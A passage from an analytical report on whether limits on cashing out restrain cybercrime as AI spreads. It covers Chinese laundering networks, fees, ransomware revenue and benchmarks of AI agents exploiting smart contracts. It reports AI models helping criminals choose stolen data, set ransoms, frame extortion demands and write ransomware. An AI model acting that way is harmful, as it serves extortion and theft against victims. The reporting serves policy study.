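| $16.1 billion | Chainalysis | Money received by the six kinds of Chinese-language service, without guarantee markets |
| $158 billion | TRM Labs | Money stolen in hacks or received by illicit entities, without later laundering |
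| Over $60 billion | TRM Labs | Money that left illicit wallets and reached exchanges and other services |
| Over $103 billion | TRM Labs | Money received by Chinese-language escrow services, including guarantee markets |

People who cite these figures often blur the differences between them. *The Money Laundering Surge*, by the consultancy Kroll, describes a "sharp spike in money laundering" in 2025 and attributes it to much the same causes that TRM gives for the rise in illicit receipts. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites the two firms' figures for the Chinese networks, $16 billion and $100 billion, as if they were similar findings, though one is about six times the other. Most of the gap comes from the escrow services, which TRM counts and Chainalysis leaves out. One of them, Huione Pay, accounts for about $73 billion.

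TRM's own figures don't measure successive stages of one flow either. The escrow services took in $103 billion, but only a little over $60 billion went from illicit wallets to services of any kind. Presumably the escrow services also handled money from sources TRM does not class as illicit, or handled some money more than once.

The totals also change after publication. TRM first put illicit receipts for 2023 at $34.8 billion and later raised that to over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. TRM's latest figure for the same year is $73.3 billion. The firm attributes part of the 2025 increase to sanctions on large new entities and to its own improved tracing, both of which can raise the total without any increase in crime. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, advises readers to treat such estimates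 as "directional rather than definitive."

Even so, an eightfold rise in five years is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on cryptocurrency laundering. It is weaker evidence that laundering as a whole has grown. Chris Urben, a former DEA agent, told Chainalysis that the biggest recent change in the Chinese networks was a rapid move from older, informal ways of transferring value to cryptocurrency. Some of the $82 billion may therefore be laundering that used to happen off the blockchain.

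### Why capital flight makes laundering cheap

China lets each citizen convert only about $50,000 a year into foreign currency. People who want to move more than that abroad, for instance to buy property, can turn to underground brokers, who need dollars to sell. Drug cartels collect dollars in the United States but have trouble depositing them in Mexico, which since 2010 has restricted how much dollar cash its banks may accept.

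According to FinCEN, the networks match these two groups. The cartel gives up dollars in the United States and receives pesos in Mexico, while a Chinese customer pays renminbi in China and receives dollars in the United States. The launderers balance the accounts among themselves, so no money has to cross a border. The networks earn most of their revenue from the large fees Chinese customers pay for dollars, so they can charge criminals less than other launderers do. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, told Chainalysis that the networks' rapid growth was "an unforeseen consequence" of China's capital controls.

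Let c be what it costs to launder a dollar, including the launderer's pay, and b the premium that the buyer of the dollar pays. The launderer breaks even when the criminal's fee is

f = c − b

If c is 8 cents and b is 7 cents (both invented figures), the criminal has to pay only 1 cent. Without the buyer, the criminal would pay 8 cents for the same work at the same risk, so people moving their savings out of China are in effect subsidizing the laundering.

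The subsidy depends on Chinese demand for dollars. If criminals brought in more dollars than Chinese customers wanted at the going premium, launderers would have to lower the premium to sell them, and the criminals' fee would rise. Looser currency controls would also raise the fee, while a rush to get money out of China would lower it even if criminals had no more money to launder. The mechanism therefore explains how capacity grew very large, but because the extra demand came from savers rather than criminals, it does not show that launderers would double capacity if cybercrime doubled.

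The evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from investigators. FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, a companion to the advisory, covers 137,153 reports that financial institutions filed from 2020 to 2024. Only 741, about half of 1 percent, mentioned capital flight or Chinese currency restrictions by name. This is weak evidence against the mechanism, because a bank sees deposits and not the reasons behind them. Some customers did tell their banks that they had paid a service to get around the restrictions.

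The reports covered $312 billion in suspicious activity. This total is not an estimate of how much the networks laundered, although politicians and journalists often quote it as a measure of their size. FinCEN warns that the amounts can include lawful transactions, failed attempts, and money going both into and out of an account. FinCEN selected reports about people with Chinese passports that also contained certain keywords, then removed false positives. The selection left out launderers without Chinese passports, so the total also can't be used to calculate the networks' share of all laundering.

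Stolen cryptocurrency fits the mechanism less well than drug cash. Stablecoins, unlike banknotes, carry a public record of who held them before. A saver who buys recently stolen ones may find that the issuer has frozen them, and will want a lower price for that risk. Stablecoins should still appeal to the same buyers, because they are already claims on dollars outside China. U.S. Treasury officials report that the networks increasingly trade dollars for stablecoins, partly to avoid large bank transfers within China that might look like capital flight, and that they increasingly launder the proceeds of fraud. Chainalysis found that the networks now handle over 10 percent of the money stolen in "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer befriends the victim before proposing a fake investment.

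### Cybercrime's share of all laundering

If cybercriminals provide only a small share of the laundering industry's business, they could bring it far more without straining it. In the best-known estimate, published in 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the money laundered worldwide in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 percent of global output. The $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025 is about 1.3 percent of that sum. Even if cybercrime proceeds doubled, launderers would have only slightly more to handle.

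Both numbers in this comparison are poor estimates. Nobody observes laundering directly, so researchers have to estimate how much criminals earn and then how much of that they launder. The first estimate alone could be far off. The US Treasury cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which knew of at least $12.7 billion in fraud losses for 2024 but thought the true total could be as high as $195.9 billion, about fifteen times as much.

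Some newer figures are less reliable. Probe International (2025), summarizing a news article, cites unnamed experts who say Chinese networks launder about $2 trillion a year, roughly half of the global total. That would put the total at about $4 trillion, and the Chinese networks alone would launder more than the UN estimated for the whole world in 2009. FinCEN's suspicious activity reports average $62 billion a year. They cover only the United States, but they don't support a figure in the trillions.

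The Treasury's own comparison is less precise but probably more reliable. It estimates US proceeds from fraud and drug trafficking at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and those from cybercrime at billions. The Treasury counts online investment scams and many other internet crimes as fraud, so these figures overstate the gap. Still, drug money and fraud against government programs are large enough that online theft is unlikely to be the main source of work for launderers as a whole.

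That puts a worldwide ceiling on laundering some distance away, but turnover doesn't measure spare capacity. Accounts tied up with drug money are not free for anything else, and someone who hides a corrupt official's bribes in real estate may have no use for a ransomware gang's bitcoin. Timing also matters, because a large sum can arrive at once. The October 2026 theft from Binance, at more than $6 billion, equaled over a third of what Chainalysis saw the Chinese-language networks receive in all of 2025.

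A gang may also be unable to reach launderers with spare capacity, for example because it knows none of them or because its contact has been arrested. Guarantee markets make introductions easier, but Chainalysis found that the mule teams advertised almost exclusively in Mandarin. A gang without access to the market can still launder only as much as its own few accounts can handle.

### What launderers charge

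Laundering fees can help show whether capacity is scarce, even though the totals are uncertain. If criminals were competing for scarce capacity, fees should rise as they tried to launder more. Published figures for fees vary widely by the type of proceeds.

California Insider's *China Became World's Largest Money Launderer* gives DEA agent Brian Clark's account of how the Chinese networks entered the market for laundering drug cash in 2015 and 2016. The usual commission had been 10 to 15 percent. The newcomers charged close to nothing for several years, and their rates have since stayed between zero and 6 percent. Urben (2023) told Congress that by 2018 the DEA was hearing of fees of 1 to 2 percent.

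| Type of proceeds | Fee or discount | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug cash before the Chinese networks | 10 to 15 percent | Clark, in California Insider |
| Drug cash after they entered | Near zero at first, then up to 6 percent | California Insider |
| Drug cash, about 2018 | 1 to 2 percent | Urben |
| Proceeds of romance, email and investment fraud | Usually 20 percent or more, in one Maryland case | U.S. Treasury |
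| Openly tainted cryptocurrency | Sometimes 10 to 20 percent below the normal price | Chainalysis |

Laundering services for drug cash improved as they got cheaper. Cartels that used the older system had to wait at least six weeks for clean money, according to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, whereas Urben described immediate delivery. The chair of a Senate Drug Caucus hearing (2024) said that the networks often gave a money-back guarantee. The guarantee makes the effective price cut larger than the drop in fees. Suppose the older launderers charged 10 percent and, to use an invented figure, lost a tenth of what they handled to police and thieves. Their clients would have kept 81 cents of each dollar on average, whereas a client who pays 2 percent and has a guarantee keeps 98.

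In June 2026 Rep. Meuser's office was still describing the networks' fees as low enough to undercut every competitor. A shortage would be expected to raise fees, so the drop in fees for a faster service is the best evidence that laundering capacity can expand a great deal. However, the figures come mainly from current and former drug agents, and Clark said that the earliest fees were meant to drive out rivals, so they may not have covered costs. Fees also fell while the networks grew, which suggests that the growth came from the subsidy from Chinese savers and not from launderers responding to better pay. The drop in fees is therefore weak evidence about e in the formula, since C₀ and f₀ had changed.

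No comparable history is available for the proceeds of cybercrime. Chainalysis's discount comes from one recent analysis and the Maryland fee from one defendant, so neither can show whether launderers charged more for stolen cryptocurrency as the volume rose from $10 billion to $82 billion.

Defenders of the ceiling can reply that the level of laundering fees is enough evidence for it. Low fees for cartels do not help a thief whose coins investigators are already watching. If that thief has to pay 10 or 20 percent when a cartel pays 2, then launderers willing to take such coins must be scarce, and those are the launderers who matter for cybercrime.

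The price difference is real, but it could exist without scarcity. Chainalysis interprets the discount as payment for the risk of seizure and prosecution. A buyer who expects to lose 12 percent of the coins to freezes and needs another 3 percent for work and profit will offer 85 cents on the dollar. Competitors who see the same risk will offer the same, so the 15 percent discount would persist however many buyers there were. The Maryland launderer took 20 percent or more and received 42 months in prison, so the fee may have been fair compensation for the risk. In the model from the previous section, a risk premium raises k, the share lost on the way, without capping C.

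The size of the discount also counts against a severe shortage. If thieves held far more stolen cryptocurrency than launderers could take, they should bid the price down much further, toward the 5 percent of face value that Florêncio and Herley took as the upper limit for stolen bank credentials. A discount of 10 to 20 percent leaves 80 to 90 cents on the dollar, but part of that may go to a middleman. Chainalysis observed the prices at which vendors offer tainted coins, and a thief who supplies such a vendor will get less. These are also advertised prices, like those Herley and Florêncio distrusted, and they leave out thieves who could not find a buyer.

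Waiting times indicate scarcity more directly than prices do. In the last quarter of 2025, vendors of tainted coins cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes, too fast for much of a queue after a vendor accepted the job. Mule teams were less predictable. One advertised that it could take same-day requests only if mules or other staff were available, and it charged an extra 30,000 renminbi (about $4,220) for long trips. Capacity seems tightest, at least from day to day, when laundering requires a person to do the work.

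## The view that AI opens ways to profit that need less laundering

The third view holds that AI changes which crimes are profitable, whereas the first two assume that criminals will keep committing the same ones. A shortage of money mules limits theft from bank accounts but not crimes whose proceeds never enter a bank. If AI makes such crimes cheap to commit, criminals can switch to them, and the shortage will limit a shrinking share of their business.

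In the model, each kind of crime i then has its own limit, and spendable income is the sum over all kinds of

(1 − kᵢ) × min(Aᵢ, Cᵢ)

Suppose a gang can take $10 million a month from bank accounts but has enough money mules to cash out only $4 million. If AI also lets it extort $3 million a month in cryptocurrency, and it knows brokers who can handle that much, it can cash out $7 million without recruiting more mules. The gain shrinks if the brokers rely on the same mules, because both routes then share the mules' limited capacity. A new route therefore helps criminals most if it removes the cash-out step, and less if it only postpones it or hands it to someone else.

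### Extortion fitted to the victim

The fullest case for new routes comes from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities, starts from a simple model of an attack's value:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to get into a system. Because exploits have been expensive to build, attackers have had to use each one on many victims, without studying any victim closely. Ransomware attackers therefore give every victim the same choice, to pay or lose their files, and people with good backups can refuse to pay.

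A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read a victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. Attackers used to choose between putting great effort into one rich target and putting almost none into each of a million poor ones. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs could let them put great effort into many targets. The models' mistakes do little to prevent this, since an attacker who fails in 10 percent of attempts loses only about 10 percent of the value.

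The team tested how well models could find valuable material, and what the search cost.

| Material | What the model found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half a million emails from the energy company Enron | Over 600 passwords, with more than 95% precision; an ordinary search tool found about 300, with just under 70% | $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the ordinary tool |
| The same emails, grouped by employee | One employee's affair with a coworker | Several thousand dollars |
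| 680 Enron audio recordings | Three discussions that incriminated the company | Up to $15 |
| One million images from the web | 12 containing sensitive financial information | About $10,000, at 1 cent an image |
| 200 browser extensions with few users | 19 real flaws, three of them serious | $270 |

Carlini and colleagues considered several of these attacks too expensive to be worthwhile in 2025. They expected that to change, because one small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. But they did not test whether anyone would pay to keep such material private, a test that would have meant blackmailing real people.

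Their model also has no limit on how much money attackers can collect in total, and it includes cash-out only as one of the costs reducing profit per exploit. The experiments therefore support the claim that AI will increase what attackers can take (A), but provide little evidence about what they can spend.

Criminals have since begun to tailor their demands to each victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's model Claude against at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude chose which data to steal and used the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, some of them above $500,000. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports a similar case that Gambit Security uncovered. Russian hackers stole about half a million files from an Israeli company, and an AI agent estimated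 that the company could afford $500,000. When the company replied that such attacks typically cost $60,000 to $80,000, the agent advised the hackers to present the payment as a kind of insurance.

A ransomware gang called TITAN claims that its AI module can sort 700 gigabytes of stolen documents in under an hour, look for signs of tax evasion, and calculate the most a victim can pay. Самусенко (2026) reports the claim in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing researchers at the security company Positive Technologies. All three accounts describe what the criminals demanded or could calculate, and none gives a sum that a victim paid.

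Better targeting may not raise ransoms much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' estimates for attacks on companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The experts largely agreed that what a company pays depends more on its finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. Experienced gangs already price their demands professionally. But the experts were judging what an AI system's skill at cryptography would add, and some objected that this has little to do with negotiation. Their low estimates are therefore weak evidence about a model that reads a victim's accounts. The estimates also concern companies, whereas Carlini and colleagues expected the largest change among ordinary people, whose files no criminal previously had time to read.

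### When the victim pays in cryptocurrency

Tailored extortion needs less laundering only because the extortionist can tell the victim to buy cryptocurrency and send it. The victim passes the exchange's identity check with genuine documents and makes the irreversible payment themselves. In a bank theft, a mule makes that payment and takes a commission.

Taking payment in cryptocurrency can spare a gang many mule accounts. If each account can take $20,000 a month, a gang that stole $500,000 from a bank would fill 25 of them in a month. A ransom of the same size can go to a single blockchain address, which is free to create. The gang needs no mule to receive the payment, but it still has to find a broker to turn the coins into money. If it sells them at a 15 percent discount, in the middle of the range that Chainalysis saw for openly tainted coins, it keeps $425,000.

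Ransomware gangs were paid this way long before LLMs existed. AI could add more victims, but each new payment would eventually need an off-ramp, a way to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Limited off-ramp capacity could therefore still hold these criminals back, even though a limited supply of bank mules no longer would.

So far, criminals who rely on AI have often failed before reaching that point. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes two hackers who used AI to break into systems, one of them at 14 or more companies, but struggled to make money from it. Lawfare also reports that JadePuffer, the AI-run ransomware whose note gave a useless payment address, had not kept the encryption keys, so it could not have restored the victim's files even for a ransom.

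The research prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) wrote a convincing personal threat that listed the victim's mortgage agreement, passport scan and prescription history. It demanded 0.75 bitcoin, but the address it gave comes from the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, so the money would have gone to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. This too is a failure to collect the money, and it doesn't show that off-ramps are at capacity.

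### Stealing from code that holds money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. A flaw in those rules can let an attacker withdraw other people's coins directly, without needing a victim to agree to pay, as extortion does. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer.

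In a December 2025 study for Anthropic's fellowship program and the research program MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal this way. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an agent had an hour to attack a simulated copy of the blockchain as it stood before the theft. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and stole a simulated $550.1 million.

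The models might have read about some of those thefts in training, so the team looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92 percent of that sum, so the total mostly reflects a couple of rich targets rather than typical attacks. The amount taken also depended on the model's skill. On one of the two flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by going after every pool of coins that the flaw exposed.

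Those tests started from contracts already known to be vulnerable, which leaves out the cost of searching. In a further test, the team ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws, and the results give a rough account of the business:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average cost of examining one contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost of the search | $3,476 |
| Simulated takings from two exploits | $3,694 |
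| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

The profit figure excludes laundering costs. A fee of 6 percent of the takings, well below the usual discount on tainted coins, would have turned the profit into a loss. But Xiao and colleagues found that the computation needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about two-thirds in six months. If the search had cost a tenth as much, the thief could have lost 90 percent of the takings to laundering and still broken even.

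Later tests have produced conflicting results on how well agents do against real targets. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) gave five agents six hours each on 22 real incidents. None produced a profitable exploit in 110 attempts, although the best agent had scored 61.1 percent on an earlier, more carefully selected set of tasks. The agents often failed to understand how a contract depended on others, or gave up after several failed transactions.

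In June, *CyberChainBench* (2026) reported much better results. Over 200 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million in simulated profit. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 made $44.7 million at a cost of 37 cents a case, or about $74 in all. These contracts also had known flaws, so the figures again leave out the search for flawed contracts. Still, they make March's result of zero a poor guide to what agents can do now.

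Attackers may run out of good targets before they run out of launderers. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much money a contract held, not on its complexity. Developers had deployed more than 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain in six months, but only 2,849 passed the team's filters, one of which required at least $1,000 in tradable funds. Other people were also looking for flaws to exploit. Four days after an agent found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

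Successful attacks tend to bring in the money all at once. In *CyberChainBench*, agents typically made nothing for a long time and then drained almost everything within a few steps. The thief then holds a large sum that anyone can see on a public ledger.

A theft from the blockchain game Munchables in March 2024 shows how hard cashing out can be. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which draws on Chainalysis's tracing, the thieves were probably North Korean IT workers, one of whom had a job as a developer on the game. They took about 17,414 ether, worth $62.5 million. Third-party bridges off the game's blockchain accepted at most 3 ether at a time, so moving everything through them would have taken over 5,800 transfers. The blockchain's own bridge had no such limit but imposed a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed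 out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day.

This case is close to the test that JadePuffer did not provide, because the attackers had the money but could not use it. The monitoring team blames poor preparation by people who knew more about smart contracts than about laundering. An AI agent trained to find flaws could leave its operator in the same position. But the obstacle was a small blockchain with limited ways to move money out, and better-prepared North Korean teams have laundered far larger thefts with the help of outside brokers. Thieves who attack code don't need a victim to agree to pay, or a bank at the start, but they still have to cash out later, often with a larger sum.

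### Spending coins without converting them

The third route would avoid cashing out altogether. After the Binance theft, White noted that North Korea might "not cash out at all", because it can trade directly in stablecoins. White's source is the monitoring team that 11 governments set up to track violations of UN sanctions on North Korea. The team reports that since at least 2023 North Korean officials have tried to pay and be paid in USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin.

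The team's five examples are less conclusive than White's remark suggests:

| Deal | North Korea's side | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Armored vehicle, nearly $1 million | Buyer | An agent intended to pay in USDT |
| Russian fuel | Buyer | A company attempted to pay in USDT |
| Several tons of gold, about $300 million | Seller | An agent sought a buyer |
| Portable air-defense missiles, over $10 million | Seller | Officials held a contract with a buyer in Sudan |
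| Military communications equipment | Seller | A customer in Laos paid partly in USDT |

The team describes only the last as a completed deal, and in that deal North Korea received stablecoins. A sale like this adds to the coins it has to spend or convert. The team also does not connect the coins in these deals to particular thefts. It writes that North Korea's hackers "must usually convert cryptocurrency into cash" before the proceeds of hacking can pay for weapons programs.

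A supplier who accepts stolen stablecoins takes on the problem of cashing them out. The supplier's workers and creditors may want ordinary money, and Tether can freeze the coins no matter who holds them. A seller who expects to lose 15 percent to freezes and brokers would ask about $1.18 million for a $1 million vehicle, so the buyer would pay for the laundering through a higher price. The arrangement can still help a buyer under sanctions, because the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team considers such payments safer and less cumbersome than carrying cash across borders, and a supplier with an ordinary business may find it easier to exchange the coins for ordinary money. The need to cash out disappears only if the supplier can spend the coins directly, and so can whoever receives them next.

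AI has little to do with this, except that it may give thieves more coins to spend. Spending cryptocurrency directly could matter more for covering the costs of crime itself. The North Korean hacking group Andariel uses ransomware to fund operating expenses such as online infrastructure. Where sellers of servers or hacking tools accept cryptocurrency, a gang can pay for further attacks without cashing out. But the cheaper AI makes those attacks, the less of its takings the gang can spend on them.

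### Many small thefts

AI may also make it worthwhile to commit thefts too small for anyone to investigate. The two exploits that GPT-5 found in new contracts brought in an average of $1,847 each. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, an LLM used a bank's website to send $500 to a chosen recipient, at a cost of about $3, though the real bank would have asked the customer to confirm a payment to someone new. A criminal who repeated such thefts thousands of times might keep each one below the amount that leads police to open a case or a bank to question a payment.

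The reply is that the money still has to come together somewhere. If n is the number of thefts in a month, s the size of each and L the amount that one account can pass in that month, the criminal needs

accounts = (n × s) / L

If each account can handle $20,000 (L), a criminal who takes $4 million needs 200 accounts, whether the money comes from 400 thefts of $10,000 or 8,000 thefts of $500. Smaller thefts help only if they raise L, for instance because fewer victims complain and the accounts last longer. They could also lower L, since a bank may find 40 payments from strangers in one month more suspicious than two. Putting fewer payments through each account would require more accounts, the expense at the center of the Fraudster's Trilemma.

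The reply is weaker if AI increases the number of thieves as well as the number of thefts. Four thousand people who each steal $1,000 a month also take $4 million, but each could use their own account, so no gang would have to recruit mules. AI does let less skilled people take part. Anthropic found a criminal who depended on Claude to write ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200 a copy, leaving the buyers to collect and launder any ransom. Thieves who use accounts in their own names are easy to identify, but that may not deter them if nobody investigates a loss of $1,000.

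North Korea's remote IT workers are the closest real example of a scheme that takes small sums on a large scale. They get jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and those posted overseas earn an average of $10,000 a month. The monitoring team estimates that the workers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Anthropic says that AI has removed the need for years of training, which used to limit how many workers the country could place. Their pay needs less explaining than stolen money because it is wages for real work. But their managers still have to supply each worker with identity documents and payment accounts, and rely on helpers abroad to pass the money on.

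## Whether criminal revenue has kept pace with automated attacks

If the difficulty of cashing out limits what criminals can earn, their revenue should grow more slowly than their attacks. TRM Labs scores criminals' adoption of AI at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from 28 in 2024, so recent revenue figures offer a rough test. The most useful figures are for ransomware, cryptocurrency theft and investment scams.

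These figures count money that criminals receive or victims report losing, not what criminals can spend. A gang that could not launder its ransoms could still collect them and keep the cryptocurrency in a wallet, so its recorded revenue would continue to rise. Flat revenue from a cryptocurrency crime therefore suggests mainly that something is stopping criminals from getting paid. Difficulty cashing out could limit that revenue only indirectly, if it led criminals to decide that further attacks weren't worth the effort.

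### Ransomware payments

*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) estimates that ransomware gangs received $820 million in 2025, down 8 percent from $892 million in 2024. The number of victims named on leak sites, where gangs publish stolen files to pressure victims, rose by 50 percent over the same period. TRM Labs counted 21 percent more active groups in 2025 than in 2024 and describes total payments as flat to down.

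The 8 percent fall may well disappear as Chainalysis identifies more of the gangs' addresses and finds more payments. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Its first estimate for 2024, since revised upward, was $813 million, and its first estimate for 2025 was about 1 percent higher. On either comparison, takings per claimed attack fell by a third or more.

However, the number of claimed attacks is a poor measure of the number of real ones. Gangs mostly list victims who have not paid, and SANS Institute's *Are ransomware victims paying less?* raises the possibility that more refusals could lengthen the lists without any increase in attacks. Verizon's annual breach report, quoted in Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year*, put the share of victims refusing to pay at 65 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. If gangs listed every victim who refused,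 that change would lengthen the lists by only about 6 percent. Duplicate listings explain some of the remaining growth. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs' sites.

The number of active ransomware gangs has swung sharply in 2026. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* shows a drop from 85 to 71 in the first quarter. By the third quarter there were 117, and they listed a record 2,830 victims, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Growth looks slower over a longer period. The security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of 2026, only 6 percent more than a year earlier, as inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports.

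The best figures on payments in 2026 come from firms that help victims respond to extortion. The table shows figures from one such firm, Coveware, based on its own cases. The 2025 row comes from TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and the others come from Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (both 2026).

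| Quarter | Share of victims who paid | Share who paid when attackers only stole data | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q2 2026 | Record low | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | Slightly over 20% | Slightly higher than in Q2 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

The share of Coveware clients who pay a ransom has stayed low, but the average payment in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.7 times as high as a year earlier. Multiplying the share by the average payment shows that the average attack on a client, counting those that brought in nothing, earned more than $200,000, up from about $87,000. Ransomware revenue may therefore be growing again.

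A few large payments can change these averages substantially. In the second quarter, the Silent Ransom group extorted large sums from law firms by threatening to expose their clients' records. GuidePoint, which negotiates for victims, saw the opposite trend. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that half of its 18 clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, at an average of $240,000, while about six of 29 paid a year later, at an average of $321,000. The total fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million even though GuidePoint handled 61 percent more cases.

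### Victims who refuse to pay

Ransom revenue is the number of attacks multiplied by the share of victims who pay and by the average payment. When more victims refuse to pay, that share falls, which cuts revenue before there is any money to launder. In the model, refusal reduces what attackers can take (A) but does not change the capacity of the cash-out network (C).

Victims have good reasons to refuse to pay that are unrelated to laundering. Those with working backups don't need the attacker's key. Those whose data was stolen can't check whether the attacker deletes it after they pay. When police took over the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid, which the gang had promised to delete. In 2026, leaked internal chats from the Silent Ransom group identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. According to Coveware,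 paying also rarely removes a company's legal duty to notify people about the breach.

The gang CL0P's campaigns show how victims' refusal to pay can limit what a large-scale attack earns. CL0P buys a flaw in software that many companies use, steals data from as many of them as it can, and then extorts each one. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, which probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars. Companies were unsure what had been taken and often saw payment as a way to end the problem. The fifth campaign, in late 2025, affected hundreds of organizations, but by then companies had become much less willing to pay to keep stolen data from being published. AI could lower the cost of such a campaign without giving victims more reason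 to believe that the gang will delete their data.

Sources disagree about how common refusal is. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports the security company Proofpoint's finding that 54 percent of victims worldwide pay. Coveware's clients have hired specialists who may help them recover without paying, so its payment rate is probably lower than the rate for all victims. Chainalysis's estimate for 2025, 28 percent, depends partly on the number of attacks that gangs claim, so it would be too low if gangs exaggerated that number on their leak sites. The share of victims who pay is therefore uncertain, but Coveware, GuidePoint and Verizon all report that it has fallen.

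Difficulty laundering money may still partly explain why ransomware payments have stayed flat. Chainalysis lists action against laundering networks among the causes, along with better incident response, badly written ransomware that victims can unlock for free, and the breakup of large gangs. It does not estimate how much each contributed. But the $820 million in ransomware payments is only about 1 percent of the $82 billion that Chainalysis thinks criminals laundered in cryptocurrency that year, so a general shortage of laundering capacity probably did not cause ransomware revenue to stall. There could still be a shortage of launderers willing to handle ransom money.

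Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. The firm attributed the fall to an "oversupply" created by automation, AI-assisted tools and large quantities of stolen credentials. This resembles the surplus of stolen passwords that Florêncio and Herley describe, where the shortage is at a later stage. The price alone is not enough to tell whether the shortage is of launderers, victims who pay, or people able to turn access into a full attack. Chainalysis also found that ransom payments ran above their usual level in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access sellers, so extra attacks still seem to bring in extra money.

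When victims refuse to pay, attackers can choose others with more to lose. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) attributes gangs' move toward large companies to shrinking profits. These companies cost more to break into but can pay a large ransom. If refusal to pay is what limits ransomware, the AI-assisted targeting that Carlini and colleagues described could raise revenue with no change in laundering capacity.

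The damage from cyberattacks may grow even if criminal revenue stays flat. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion, three times what Chainalysis found all ransomware gangs collected that year.

### Cryptocurrency theft

TRM Labs counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, but losses fell. Its report *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* puts losses for the half-year at under $1 billion, whereas thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit alone in February 2025. Attacks on flaws in smart contracts made up most of the increase in hacks but only a small share of the losses.

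Eight of the hacks, about 4 percent, accounted for about 75 percent of the money. Two thefts in April, from the trading platform Drift Protocol and the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO, together brought in about $577 million. The 190 or so hacks outside those eight averaged about $1.3 million each. At that average, the 118 additional hacks would have added about $150 million, or about one-fortieth of the Binance theft.

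Other firms' counts show the same concentration. The figures below come from Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026*, which reports the security firm Blockaid's count; EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026); and Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026), which uses data from the security firm CertiK.

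| Period in 2026 | Losses | Where the money was lost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | Just under $1 billion | About 75% in 4% of 201 hacks | TRM Labs |
| January to June | $1.1 billion | 64% in four of 212 hacks | Unchained |
| October | $6.5 billion | 97.4% in one of 45 incidents | EconoTimes |
| November | $268 million | 77% in 11 wallet breaches | Rivas |

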